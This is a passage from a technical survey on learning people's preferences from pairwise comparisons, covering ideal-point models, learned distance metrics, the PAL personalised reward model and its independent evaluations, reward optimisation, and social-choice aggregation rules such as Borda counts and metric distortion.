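The general proof uses the same idea. For a given M, each answer is one linear equation in the d coordinates of v. If the differences between the compared options are linearly independent, up to d equations always have a solution. Wang and colleagues define general position so that any d pairs have linearly independent differences, unless some of the pairs form a closed loop, in which case the last answer in the loop follows from the others. Points chosen at random almost always meet this condition.

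If a person answers d + 1 questions, d of the answers are needed to determine that person's pseudo-ideal point, which leaves one to help determine M. In ten dimensions, 55 people who each answer 11 well-chosen questions are enough to determine M exactly, while answers from a million people who each answer 10 questions give no information about it. With a 4,096-dimensional embedding, each person would have to answer at least 4,097 questions, which hardly anyone would do.

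The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because it allows the ideal points to be anything at all. A wrong M can fit the answers only if the ideal points depend on which questions each person got, which is very unlikely if the researcher assigns the questions at random. The average pseudo-ideal point should then be about the same in every large group, so the researcher can combine the groups' average answers as if one person had answered all the questions. However, this assumes that people report exact differences, which they don't. With ordinary answers, the researcher would need a further assumption, such as normally distributed ideal points, and could then determine M only up to scale.

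### Options that share a line or a plane

Wang and colleagues found another way out, which makes no assumption about the ideal points. Add a coffee D with two teaspoons of sugar and no milk. A, B and D lie on a line, so they are not in general position. If the same person reports that D is 4 nearer to their ideal than A, then

4M₁₁ + 2v₁ = −4.

Subtracting twice the equation for B leaves 2M₁₁ = 2, so the weight on sugar is 1. These two answers would be enough even if coffee had a hundred other features. A series of cups that differ only in milk gives M₂₂ in the same way. A third series, in which sugar and milk increase together, gives M₁₁ + 2M₁₂ + M₂₂, and therefore the interaction M₁₂. A different person can judge each series.

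This works even if the series contains nobody's ideal coffee. Suppose every cup contains 40 millilitres of milk. Someone whose ideal is two teaspoons of sugar and 30 millilitres of milk, and whose squared distance is s² + k² + sk, will choose among these cups as if their ideal were 1.5 teaspoons. Wang and colleagues call the 1.5-teaspoon cup a phantom ideal point and prove that such a point exists for any group of options that lie in a line, a plane or a larger flat space.

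Their algorithm first learns the distance within each such group and then combines the results into a single M. For groups that lie in r dimensions, each person has to answer only r + 1 questions. Together, the groups must cover enough directions, and each must contain enough options. If every group is a line, learning M in ten dimensions requires at least 55 groups.

In simulations with ten dimensions, 80 lines and noisy answers, the algorithm recovered M well even when each person answered only two questions, as long as there were enough people for each line. It also worked when options lay slightly off their lines, but not when they were scattered widely. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers may have a reason to prefer embeddings in which items fall into low-dimensional groups, because these would make people's preferences easier to learn, but they tested only artificial data and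 did not look for such groups in existing embeddings.

### Distances that bend

No choice of M can fit the preferences of the person who likes iced and hot coffee but not lukewarm. Adding the distance from 35 °C as a feature solved that problem. A more systematic approach is to replace each option x with a longer list of features, φ(x), such as its original features plus their squares and products, and to learn a Mahalanobis distance between these lists.

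The list can be very long, but the researcher doesn't have to write it out. A kernel is a function k(x, y) that gives the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y) directly, and the squared distance between the two lists is

k(x, x) − 2k(x, y) + k(y, y).

With one feature, for example, the kernel (1 + xy)² corresponds to the list 1, √2·x, x². The Gaussian kernel, e^(−‖x−y‖²/2σ²), corresponds to an infinite list. Before any weights are learned, the squared distance it gives rises quickly for nearby options and levels off at 2 for distant ones.

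*Metric Learning in an RKHS* (Tatli, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the first guarantees for learning such distances from comparisons. An RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is a kernel's space of feature lists. Even when the lists are infinitely long, the fit depends only on the differences between those in the training data, so n options require a matrix of at most n rows and columns. The number of comparisons that guarantees good predictions depends on how many combinations of features matter, not on the length of the lists. In one simulation, reaching 70 per cent accuracy took about 1,000 comparisons when two combinations mattered and about 5,000 when ten did.

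Tatli and colleagues also placed points along a spiral and measured the true distance between them along the curve, so two points on neighbouring turns could be close in a straight line but far apart along the spiral. The polynomial, Gaussian and related Laplacian kernels predicted comparisons better than an ordinary Mahalanobis distance. On about 190,000 human judgements of 100 foods, the Gaussian kernel did best. But the researchers had reduced the foods' embeddings to two dimensions. The Mahalanobis distance then had only three numbers to adjust, so it was not a strong baseline.

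The people in the food study said which of two foods was more like a third. A preference comparison has the same form, except that the third item is the person's ideal, which the researcher can't see. Each new person therefore adds unknowns that these guarantees do not cover. The results support the idea that describing human similarity judgements requires a nonlinear distance, but they do not establish how many preference comparisons are needed to learn one.

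### Finding the distribution without finding the people

Sometimes it is enough to know how ideal points are distributed across a population, without knowing any individual's, as when a company wants to launch a new ice cream. Tatli, Chen and Vinayak (2024), in *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study how much a researcher can learn about this distribution when each person answers a single question. They assume that the distance is Euclidean and already known.

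When the options and ideal points lie on a line, one answer per person is enough to estimate the share of people with each ordering that the questions can distinguish. In the earlier example, the options A, B, C and D are at 0, 1, 3 and 7. If 10 per cent of one random group prefer A to B, then about 10 per cent of the population have ideals below 0.5. If 30 per cent of another random group prefer A to C, then about 30 per cent have ideals below 1.5. About 20 per cent therefore have ideals between the two midpoints, which gives them the ordering BACD. These estimates approach the true shares as the groups grow.

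In two or more dimensions, this no longer works. Suppose half the people in one group prefer the sweeter of two coffees, and half the people in another group prefer the milkier of two others. The answers would be the same whether everyone who likes sugar also likes milk, nobody who likes sugar likes milk, or the two tastes are unrelated. Each new question adds only one percentage, while the number of regions in the plane grows with the square of the number of questions.

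The percentages still limit how many people can be in each region. If 90 per cent prefer the sweeter coffee and 80 per cent the milkier one, then between 70 and 80 per cent must be in the region where people prefer both. Tatli and colleagues derive such bounds for every region. To get a single estimate, they assume that neighbouring regions contain similar densities of people. This assumption can be wrong, and if people are concentrated in a few places, their guarantee allows for an error that asking more people does not remove.

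To test the method on real preferences, the researchers had 6,000 online workers compare five shoes in pairs. They estimated the true distribution from workers who had answered every question, then tried to recover it using only one answer from each of the others. If researchers can ask each person two questions, a simpler option is to ask everyone about both sugar and milk, which would show directly how the two tastes are related.

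Political scientists have a similar problem because a secret ballot reveals only how many people voted for each candidate. Merlo and de Paula (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of Preference Distributions When Voters Are Ideological*, treat each election as dividing the space of political views into regions, each containing the voters nearest to one candidate. Elections with different candidates divide the space in different places, which helps because the ambiguity in the coffee example comes from having only two dividing lines. In 1936, Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved that the share of a population on one side of every possible hyperplane determines the whole distribution.

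A researcher who has estimated the distribution of ideal points can use it as the prior in a Bayesian search for a new person's ideal point. The search then starts where ideal points are common instead of treating all locations as equally likely, so it should need fewer questions. Assuming that everyone's ideal point is a weighted average of a few shared prototypes reduces the number further, because the search then has to estimate only a few weights for each new person.

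## Ideal points in reward models for text and image generators

Chen and colleagues designed PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, to predict which of two AI-generated texts or images a particular person will prefer. It uses shared prototypes and only a few of that person's earlier choices. Version A scores outputs by their distance from an ideal point, and version B uses an inner product.

### How PAL works

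PAL starts from an existing AI model's embedding of the prompt and the output. In the setup that needs the least compute, training does not change this model. A small two-layer neural network, f, then maps the embedding into a new space where distances should match human judgements better.

Everyone shares the map f and K prototypes, p₁ to p_K. Each person has K weights, which are zero or positive and add up to 1. Their ideal point is the weighted average

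u = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K.

For example, if there are two prototypes on a line, at one and three teaspoons of sugar, a person with weights 0.6 and 0.4 has an ideal of 1.8 teaspoons. In version A, an output with embedding x has the score

−‖f(x) − f(u)‖².

The published paper leaves out the minus sign and calls the result a reward, although people prefer the output with the lower value. In a footnote to an earlier draft, Chen and colleagues remark that it is a cost. With the minus sign, a higher score means a better output, as in other reward models. A developer who trained a chatbot to maximise the quantity as printed would get the answers furthest from what the person wants.

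Training starts from random values and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of comparisons from everyone's data.
2. Compute each person's ideal point from their current weights, and score both outputs.
3. Compute the loss, which is low when the preferred output scores well above the other one.
4. Change f, the prototypes and the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

With a logistic link, the loss is the logarithmic penalty for unlikely answers described earlier. Training fits f and the prototypes to everyone's choices, but fits each person's weights only to that person's own choices.

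For a new person, PAL keeps f and the prototypes fixed and fits only that person's weights. Because the weights add up to 1, PAL has to fit only K − 1 numbers. In the coffee example there is only one, the weight on the three-teaspoon prototype. If the newcomer prefers two teaspoons to one, their ideal is above 1.5 and this weight is above 0.25. If they also prefer one teaspoon to three, their ideal is below 2 and the weight is below 0.5. Before a newcomer has answered anything, PAL can use the average ideal point of the people it has already fitted.

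### Ideal points that depend on the prompt

In version A, a person has one ideal point for all prompts. But someone may want a single word when they ask for the capital of France and several paragraphs when they ask what caused the First World War. The map f therefore has to use the prompt to place good answers to both questions near the same point.

Version B lets the target move instead. It gives an output the score

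f(x) · z(c), where z(c) = w₁g₁(c) + … + w_K g_K(c).

Here c is the embedding of the prompt, and x is now the embedding of the output alone. Each prototype is a small network, g_k, that turns the prompt into a vector. The paper's formula as printed again favors the lower value, but reversing the direction of z corrects this.

Because the vectors f(x) all have length 1, this gives the same ranking as distance for any one person and prompt. The two versions still treat mixed tastes differently. Suppose one prototype represents short answers and the other long ones. Someone halfway between them can have a medium-length ideal in version A. In version B, if the two prototype vectors point in exactly opposite directions, they cancel out, so the person's z is zero and the model predicts no preference between answers.

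Chen and colleagues recommend version B as the default. They found that version A could compete with it in most settings but might need more engineering work.

### How many comparisons each person needs

Chen and colleagues prove their results about sample size for version A with a linear map f, which makes the distance a Mahalanobis distance. Suppose N people each answer m comparisons in d dimensions. The fitted model's expected loss then exceeds that of the best model of this kind by at most about

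√((d² + Kd + KN) / (Nm)),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If N is at least about d², this simplifies to √(K/m). The number of comparisons per person therefore has to grow in proportion to K, whereas in Canal and colleagues' result without prototypes it grows in proportion to d.

This saving depends on having enough people, since they all share one learned distance. With a 4,096-dimensional embedding, d² is about 17 million. With 1,000 people and two prototypes, there are still about 8,400 unknowns per person, nearly all of them from the matrix M, compared with about 12,500 if everyone has an unrestricted ideal point.

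Prototypes remove the obstacle to learning M that Wang and colleagues found when each person answers d or fewer questions. With K prototypes, each person has only K − 1 unknowns of their own, so any answers beyond the first K − 1 can help determine the parameters everyone shares.

For a newcomer, the corresponding bound has two parts:

√((d² + dK²) / N) + √(K/m).

The first part reflects how well the shared distance and prototypes suit people who were not in the training data. It shrinks when more people take part in training, but not when the same people answer more questions. The second part depends on the newcomer's own m answers.

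The proofs assume that the compared options are independent random points on a sphere, but two answers to the same prompt usually share a topic and much of their content. The proofs also assume that training finds the best possible fit and that the loss stays between 0 and 1, but the logistic loss can exceed 1. They don't cover version B or a neural network f, which produced most of PAL's reported results.

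Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the number of prototypes on simulated data that fit the model's assumptions. They created 100 people in three groups, each group with its own ideal point in the plane, and gave the model 100 comparisons from each person. The model predicted 72 per cent of new choices with one prototype, 84 per cent with two and 91 per cent with three. The single prototype ended up near the average of the three true ideal points, which did not match any group's ideal.

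### Summaries labelled by length

PAL's largest reported gain comes from a dataset of Reddit post summaries. People had originally compared these summaries, but Chen and colleagues used a version of the dataset with artificial preferences. Its creators took the ten people who had made the most comparisons, divided them into two groups, and marked the longer summary as preferred by the larger group and the shorter one as preferred by the smaller group. To test PAL on newcomers, Chen and colleagues relabelled comparisons from 31 more people in the same way.

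The main competitor was P-DPO, a form of direct preference optimisation that learns a separate embedding for each person or combines a few shared ones. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly. PAL had ten comparisons from each newcomer.

| Method | Prototypes | People in training | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, version B, language model trained too | 2 | 92.8 | 91.6 |
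| PAL, version A, language model trained too | 2 | 90.0 | 73.4 |
| PAL, version B, frozen embeddings | 2 | 79.5 | 74.9 |
| PAL, version A, frozen embeddings | 2 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| PAL, version B, language model trained too | 1 | 60.0 | – |
| PAL, version A, language model trained too | 1 | 61.3 | – |
| P-DPO, better of two variants | – | 91.1 | 55.3 |
| Direct preference optimisation, same for everyone | – | 58.9 | 55.4 |

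The best version of PAL used a language model with about 350 million parameters, while P-DPO used one with 6.7 billion. PAL can therefore use a much smaller model to detect two opposed groups and identify which one a newcomer belongs to.

However, the task is very easy, because a program that counts words would only need to learn whether each person wants the longer or the shorter summary. This probably explains why version B gained almost nothing from more answers, reaching only 92.0 per cent with 100 comparisons from each newcomer.

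P-DPO treats everyone outside its training data alike, so it made no use of the newcomers' comparisons. The gap of 36 percentage points for newcomers is therefore evidence that adapting to them helps, but not that PAL adapts to them better than another method would.

The frozen embeddings did much worse here, but the result depends on which language model supplies them. With embeddings from DistilBERT, a small model designed to represent text, the frozen version A predicted 73.0 per cent of choices instead of 52.9 per cent.

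### Image preferences

Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people chose between two images generated from the same prompt. PickScore, a leading reward model for images, was trained on the dataset's first edition. More than half of the test pairs in the second edition overlap with that training data, so the fair comparison uses the remaining 7,804 pairs. On these, PAL's version B predicted 70.5 per cent of choices and PickScore 68.0 per cent. PAL predicted 70.0 per cent when it, like PickScore, was trained only on the first edition.

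PAL has only 6.3 million trained parameters, while PickScore has about a billion, and PAL can be trained on one consumer graphics card. But PAL uses embeddings from CLIP, a frozen model of nearly a billion parameters that represents images and text in the same space, so a developer still has to run CLIP on every image.

The Pick-a-Pic result provides no evidence about personal ideal points, because the model used a single prototype and so assigned everyone the same preferences. Chen and colleagues had little reason to use more prototypes, since people who judged the same pair of images in the training data agreed 94 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute this agreement to strict instructions that made annotators apply the same criteria instead of expressing their own tastes.

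Chen and colleagues tested PAL on image preferences by adding artificial disagreement to the Pick-a-Pic dataset. They split 234 of its users into two equal groups and assigned one a preference for warm colours and the other a preference for cold colours. In half of the altered pairs, they gave the preferred image a filter in the colour the user's group liked. In the other half, they gave the rejected image a filter in the colour the group disliked, so that a model couldn't succeed by always choosing the filtered image. When every pair contained a filter, PAL correctly predicted 95.2 per cent of choices, compared with 75.4 per cent for a single reward model shared by all users.

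This shows that PAL can combine a shared judgement of image quality with opposite tastes in colour. But as with the summaries, the researchers built a simple difference between two groups into the data and then recovered it. Real tastes may be harder to separate, and the test covered only people who were already in the training data.

### Tests on real users

Independent researchers have tested PAL on people's actual choices. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) made the first large comparison in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They used conversations from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. They kept people with at least five comparisons, questions on which tastes could plausibly differ, and pairs of answers on which five AI judges disagreed.

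Besides PRISM, Lee and colleagues tested PAL on the Reddit summaries, this time with the annotators' real choices. The table compares PAL's accuracy in both studies with that of a single Bradley–Terry reward model for everyone.

| Study and language model | Data | PAL | Single reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | Chatbot Arena | 60.6% | 69.0% |
| Ryan and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | Chatbot Arena | 56.7% | 68.3% |
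| Ryan and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | PRISM | 56.8% | 61.7% |
| Ryan and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | PRISM | 54.2% | 64.3% |
| Lee and colleagues, 0.6 billion parameters | Reddit, 100 comparisons per person | 59.8% | 59.5% |
| Lee and colleagues, 0.6 billion parameters | Reddit, 150 comparisons per person | 61.2% | 60.9% |
| Lee and colleagues, 0.6 billion parameters | PRISM | 60.8% | 60.1% |

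PAL looks much worse in the first study, but the single model there had the advantage of learning from the unfiltered data, which included about 23,000 training comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The filtered Chatbot Arena data contained only 1,338 comparisons, and only 23 of the people in it were available for training, which is very few for learning shared prototypes. *P-GenRM* (2026) gives similar figures, with PAL at 57 to 59 per cent on the two datasets and a single fine-tuned model at 67 to 71 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 63 per cent on PRISM.

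Lee and colleagues' comparison is more even, and PAL's advantage in it is less than one percentage point. In the Reddit results, going from one prototype to two raised accuracy by about 30 points when the labels followed length, but personalisation with PAL added 0.3 points when the labels were people's real choices between summaries.

One reason may be that the organisers of the Reddit data kept only annotators who agreed well enough with the researchers' own judgements. That would have removed many of the differences that PAL is meant to learn. This explanation doesn't apply to PRISM, whose organisers recruited people from many countries and asked about controversial subjects. But each person supplied few comparisons, so PAL may have had too little data to find the differences that exist.

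Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report even lower accuracy for PAL in *Personalized RewardBench*. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, PAL did no better than guessing, at 49 to 51 per cent. With a 3-billion-parameter model it reached 57 to 62 per cent, while a Bradley–Terry model reached 69 to 71 per cent. But their benchmark has only one question per person, so they could not fit anyone's weights from comparisons. Instead, they added a network to predict the weights from a person's earlier posts, so they tested a different model from the original PAL.

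### Whether distance or sharing explains the gains

The Reddit experiment with artificial labels most clearly separates the effect of using a distance as the score from the effect of allowing people to differ. Moving from one prototype to two raised accuracy from 61.3 to 90.0 per cent in version A and from 60.0 to 92.8 per cent in version B. The gain was large whether or not the score was a distance, so it came from allowing people to differ.

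P-DPO, which doesn't use ideal points, did nearly as well for people in its training data, with at least 1,000 comparisons from each of them. PAL's sharing is more useful for new users, because a few answers are enough to fit its few weights.

The distance version never had a clear advantage. It was 18 points behind version B for newcomers on the Reddit summaries, and on the first edition of Pick-a-Pic it predicted 69.3 per cent of choices, while version B predicted 71.1 per cent. These results suggest that developers gain little by measuring distance explicitly once they can train the embedding. They aren't evidence against ideal points in general, because version B has an ideal direction for each prompt.

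None of these experiments really tests whether people have a best amount of something. Each artificial annotator always wanted either longer or shorter summaries, and a linear score describes both preferences perfectly. A better test would include people who like medium-length summaries and dislike both extremes. Ryan and colleagues implemented PAL with a dot product, or inner product, so their independent results test shared prototypes but not distance.

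Most later personalised reward models still share components across people but no longer use distance in the score. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), like LoRe, models each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared base rewards. It adds learned starting weights, which should need only a few adjustments to suit a new person.

Lee and colleagues use distance to set the weights on shared base rewards, and an output's score is still a weighted sum. They represent each person as a cloud of possible tastes, which is larger when the data are scarce or inconsistent, and give more weight to base rewards whose own clouds are nearby. This method predicted 62.9 per cent of choices on the Reddit data with 150 comparisons per person and 61.8 per cent on PRISM, one to two percentage points better than PAL. The comparison supports modelling uncertainty about people with few answers, but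 the improvement is small.

### Using the score to steer a generator

The simplest way to use a personal reward model is best-of-n sampling: generate several outputs, score them all and show the person the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores matters. The generator does not change, so it can serve everyone.

The alternative is reinforcement learning, where the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. If training exactly maximises the average score minus β times the penalty for moving away from the original model, the new probability of each output is its original probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

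This formula shows how a score that peaks differs from one that keeps rising. Suppose the lengths of a chatbot's answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. Let x be the length in hundreds of words. One score is −(x − 3)², which peaks at 300 words. The other is 2x, which has the same slope at 200 words but keeps rising. The table gives the average length after training.

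| β | Score that peaks at 300 words | Score that keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 233 words | 250 words |
| 0.1 | 283 words | 700 words |
| 0.01 | 298 words | 5,200 words |

With a large penalty, the two scores have similar effects. As the penalty shrinks, the first model settles at the ideal length, while the second writes longer and longer answers. The rising score lengthens answers less under best-of-n sampling, which can choose only from what the original model produces. The best of 16 answers would average about 290 words, and the best of 1,000 about 360.

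Both versions of PAL cap the score, version A at zero and version B at the length of z, which is at most 1. Many ordinary reward models have no such limit. But a limit does not guarantee that people will like the highest-scoring output, because the ideal point lies in the space that f produces, and f may place a bad output close to it. The harder a generator searches for high scores, the more likely it is to find such outputs.

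A model can also fit a peak to a quality that shouldn't have one. A peak makes sense for length, but nobody wants an answer to be only moderately accurate. If a reward model made the same mistake about accuracy that Xu and Davenport's model made about test scores, training would stop improving the chatbot's answers once they reached the peak, and could even make them worse.

Ma and colleagues give an example of how strong optimisation can go wrong. They used six general reward models to steer a small language model, and another AI judged how well the results met each user's requirements. The original model scored 0.14 on average. Best-of-16 sampling raised the score to between 0.18 and 0.23 with all six reward models. Results varied much more under reinforcement learning with no penalty for moving away from the original model. Two reward models raised the score to about 0.33, but two others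 lowered it to 0.09 and 0.08.

Accuracy on comparisons predicted these results poorly. The reward model with the lowest accuracy came second out of six in both best-of-16 sampling and reinforcement learning. So even if PAL predicted choices much better, it might not be good at guiding a generator.

Chen and colleagues suggest both uses for PAL but test neither, and they do not describe a product that uses it. Lee and colleagues included a best-of-8 test for people in PRISM who were not in the training data. Each reward model chose one of eight answers in different styles, and an AI judge compared that choice with the choice of a single reward model used for everyone. Lee and colleagues' method did best in every group of users. The judge saw each person's profile, but the people themselves did not say which answers they liked.

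### People whom the prototypes do not cover

A weighted average with no negative weights lies within the convex hull of the prototypes, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. In the example with prototypes at one and three teaspoons of sugar, PAL can only place a person's ideal between one and three. If a newcomer's true ideal is five, the closest PAL can get is three, so it predicts that they will choose three teaspoons over four, although they prefer four. Asking them more questions would not help, because the weight on the three-teaspoon prototype is already 1.

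PAL can also misfit someone whose taste is not extreme. If one prototype is one teaspoon of sugar and no milk, and the other is three teaspoons and 40 millilitres of milk, any mixture of the two with more sugar also has more milk, so no weights describe someone who likes three teaspoons and no milk. In general, K prototypes can cover a region of at most K − 1 dimensions. In version A, the map f can bend this region because PAL averages the prototypes before applying f, but each person's weights still contain only K − 1 independent numbers.

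This can happen to people in the training data too. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, people's ideal points were mixtures of three true prototypes, but the model had only two. The fitted prototypes settled near two of the true ones, with neither near the third. Cai and colleagues try to reduce this problem by giving more weight in training to people whose choices their model predicts badly.

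Adding prototypes enlarges the region, but each newcomer then has to answer more questions. Chen and colleagues saw this in an experiment with simulated people with different interests, such as art or mathematics. They suggest that a future version could learn new prototypes as people with unfamiliar tastes arrive. Until then, a developer can look for newcomers whose choices the model still predicts badly after they have answered many questions. If the best fit for such a person puts all the weight on one prototype, their ideal point may lie beyond it.

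## Fitting one reward to people with different ideal points

Most developers train one reward model for everyone. They pool the comparisons from all their raters and fit one score to each answer, without using who made which choice. If the raters have different ideal points, no single set of scores can match every rater, and the fitting method determines how much each person's preferences count.

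### One score for two groups

Suppose a café can serve coffee with 0, 1 or 3 teaspoons of sugar, but must serve every customer the same amount. Two thirds of its customers want no sugar and one third want three teaspoons. The table gives each option's average distance from the customers' ideal points and the share of comparisons it wins if every customer judges every pair without error.

| Teaspoons | Average squared distance | Average distance | Comparisons won |
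|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 33% |

One teaspoon is best on average if a customer's dissatisfaction grows with the squared distance from their ideal amount, but no sugar is best if it grows with the plain distance. No sugar also ranks first in the pairwise comparisons, since two thirds of the customers prefer it to either alternative.

Both measures give each customer the same ranking, so this agreement is not evidence for plain distance. The measures differ in the size of each gain or loss, which error-free choices don't reveal. Moving from no sugar to one teaspoon raises both the distance and the squared distance by 1 for the larger group. For the smaller group, the distance falls from 3 to 2, a gain of 1, but the squared distance falls from 9 to 4, a gain of 5.

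Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this. Even with unlimited error-free comparisons from a mixed population, no method can always rank options by their average score. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, points out that multiplying one person's scores by ten leaves their ranking unchanged, so rankings alone can't put different people's scores on a common scale. A shared space provides that scale by assuming that a teaspoon too many counts the same for everyone.

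An option's average squared distance from a group's ideal points equals its squared distance from their mean, plus a constant that measures how spread out the points are. In the café, the mean is 1 and the constant is 2, so the three averages are 1 + 2, 0 + 2 and 4 + 2. If squared distance is the right measure, then a single ideal point at the mean represents the group's average exactly, in any number of dimensions. But fitting one score to pooled comparisons doesn't generally find that point.

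### The median and majority cycles

As in the earlier example of three voters on a line, the majority ranks the options as the median person does, so its preferences can't form a cycle. Suppose an odd number of people choose between x and y, and x is nearer to the median and to the left of y. The midpoint between the options is then to the right of the median, so the median person and everyone to their left, who together make up more than half of the group, prefer x. If x is to the right of y, the same argument applies with left and right swapped.

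In the café, the median is 0, so the option with no sugar wins. The median also minimizes the average distance to people's ideal points, just as the mean minimizes the average squared distance.

With two features, usually no point wins every vote. Suppose the café offers black coffee (A), coffee with four teaspoons of sugar and no milk (B), and coffee with 40 millilitres of milk and no sugar (C). The table gives three people's squared distances from these options, with milk in units of 10 millilitres.

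| Ideal coffee | A | B | C | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 teaspoon, no milk | 1 | 9 | 17 | ABC |
| 4 teaspoons, 30 ml | 25 | 9 | 17 | BCA |
| 1 teaspoon, 30 ml | 10 | 18 | 2 | CAB |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Everyone has a fixed ideal point and makes no mistakes, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

A pooled Bradley–Terry model gives all three coffees the same score, because each wins half of its comparisons. Their average squared distances are also equal, at 12, so the equal scores are right under that measure. The average plain distances are 3.1 for A, 3.4 for B and 3.2 for C. If plain distance is the right measure, A is best, but the pooled comparisons don't show this.

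Even on a line, the median result depends on error-free answers. According to Goyal and Sarmasarkar's *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024), Hinich showed in 1977 that it fails when people vote with some randomness. Suppose two thirds of the café's customers want no sugar, the rest want three teaspoons, and all of them choose between none and one teaspoon. If a logistic link turns differences in squared distance into probabilities, those who want no sugar choose it with probability 0.73, and those who want three teaspoons choose one teaspoon with probability 0.99. One teaspoon then wins with 51 per cent of the votes, although most customers want none. With plain distance, both probabilities are 0.73 and no sugar wins with 58 per cent.

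Errors can therefore carry information about how strongly people feel. If the customers were more consistent, for instance because all their scores were ten times as large, the no-sugar option would again win two thirds of the votes. This information is useful only if people who answer more consistently also care more, but they may just be paying closer attention.

### What a pooled fit recovers

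Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others. They assume that people compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each option any score. This follows because the best-fitting model predicts the correct total number of wins for every option, and an option's predicted total rises with the score the model gives it.

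In the café with error-free customers, the fitted scores are 0.47 for no sugar, 0 for one teaspoon and −0.47 for three. The model predicts that no sugar beats one teaspoon 61 per cent of the time and three teaspoons 72 per cent of the time. The true figure is 67 per cent for both. The model matches each option's total wins but gets the win rate for every pair wrong.

No other scores would match all the pairs. The odds are two to one for no sugar over one teaspoon, and two to one for one teaspoon over three. Under the Bradley–Terry model these odds multiply, giving four to one for no sugar over three teaspoons, but the true odds are again two to one. The same problem arises when each person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With scores based on plain distance and a logistic link, multiplying the odds gives 2.3 to one, but the customers' pooled answers give 1.9 to one.

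Pukdee and colleagues show that the model fits pooled preference rates exactly when those rates could come from drawing the preferred answer and the rejected answer independently of each other. Pooling people with different ideal points usually breaks this condition.

A Borda count also depends on which other options people compare. Suppose the café adds cups with 5.4 and 5.6 teaspoons, which are nobody's favourite. Everyone prefers one teaspoon to both, but customers who want three teaspoons prefer both to no sugar. One teaspoon now wins 75 per cent of its comparisons and no sugar still wins 67 per cent. The pooled fit therefore ranks one teaspoon first, although two thirds of the customers prefer no sugar to every other option. If the café asked about no sugar and one teaspoon far more often than about the other pairs, no sugar would rank first again.

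An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers end up using this voting rule even when they intend to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count does rank options by their average score if each person's deviations from the average scores are independent across options and follow the same distribution for every option, with exceptions for some unusual distributions. People with different ideal points don't meet this condition. Someone who wants more sugar than average will rate all the sweet cups higher than average, so their deviations for those cups are not independent.

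Borda counts also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose that 35 per cent of the customers want three teaspoons and the rest want none. If everyone is honest, no sugar wins 65 per cent of its comparisons and one teaspoon wins 50 per cent. If the customers who want three teaspoons all claim to like one teaspoon best, its share rises to 67.5 per cent and it comes first, which they prefer to no sugar winning.

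To detect hidden disagreement, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to give each answer a distribution of scores instead of one number. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the model, differences between answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the two were combined. Another version, using the low end of each distribution to rank answers, ranked the harmful answer higher for 13 per cent of prompts designed to provoke one, compared with 25 per cent for an ordinary reward model.

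### How much choosing by rankings can lose

In *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*, Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl began the study of how much worse than the best option a choice can be when it is based only on people's rankings, with people and options placed in a shared space. The metric distortion of a rule is the largest possible ratio of the average distance from people to the option it chooses to the average distance from people to the best option, over all positions that fit the rankings. The distance must satisfy the triangle inequality, so the results cover plain Euclidean distance but not squared distance.

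Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) explain in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* why no rule that always picks a single option can guarantee a ratio below 3. Suppose one person prefers a cup with no sugar and another prefers two teaspoons. The rankings give no reason to favour either cup, so the rule might pick no sugar. But the first person's ideal might be just below one teaspoon, and the second person's exactly two. No sugar is then about 1.5 teaspoons from their ideals on average, while two teaspoons is about 0.5 away, which gives a ratio of about 3. A coin toss would give an average of about 1 and a ratio of about 2. If dissatisfaction grew with squared distance, picking no sugar would give a ratio of about 5.

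Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* that if a majority prefers x to y, the average distance from people's ideal points to x is at most three times the average distance to y. Let D be the distance between x and y. Anyone who prefers x is at least D/2 from y, so the average distance to y is at least D/4. Choosing x instead of y doesn't increase the distance for those who prefer x, and increases it by at most D for each of the others, who are at most half of the group. The average therefore rises by at most D/2, which is no more than twice the average distance to y.

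On a line, the median person's favourite beats every other option by majority, so its average distance from people is never more than three times that of the best option. When majorities cycle, there may be no option that beats all the others. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found a rule that guarantees a ratio of at most 3 even then, in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020). Their rule uses everyone's full ranking, whereas pooled comparisons give only the share of people who prefer one option to another. The table shows the lowest ratio that a rule can guarantee in each case.

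| Information | Rule picks one option | Rule may pick at random |
|---|---|---|
| Full rankings | 3 | between 2.113 and 2.144 |
| Share preferring each option in each pair | between 3.113 and 3.931 | 3 |

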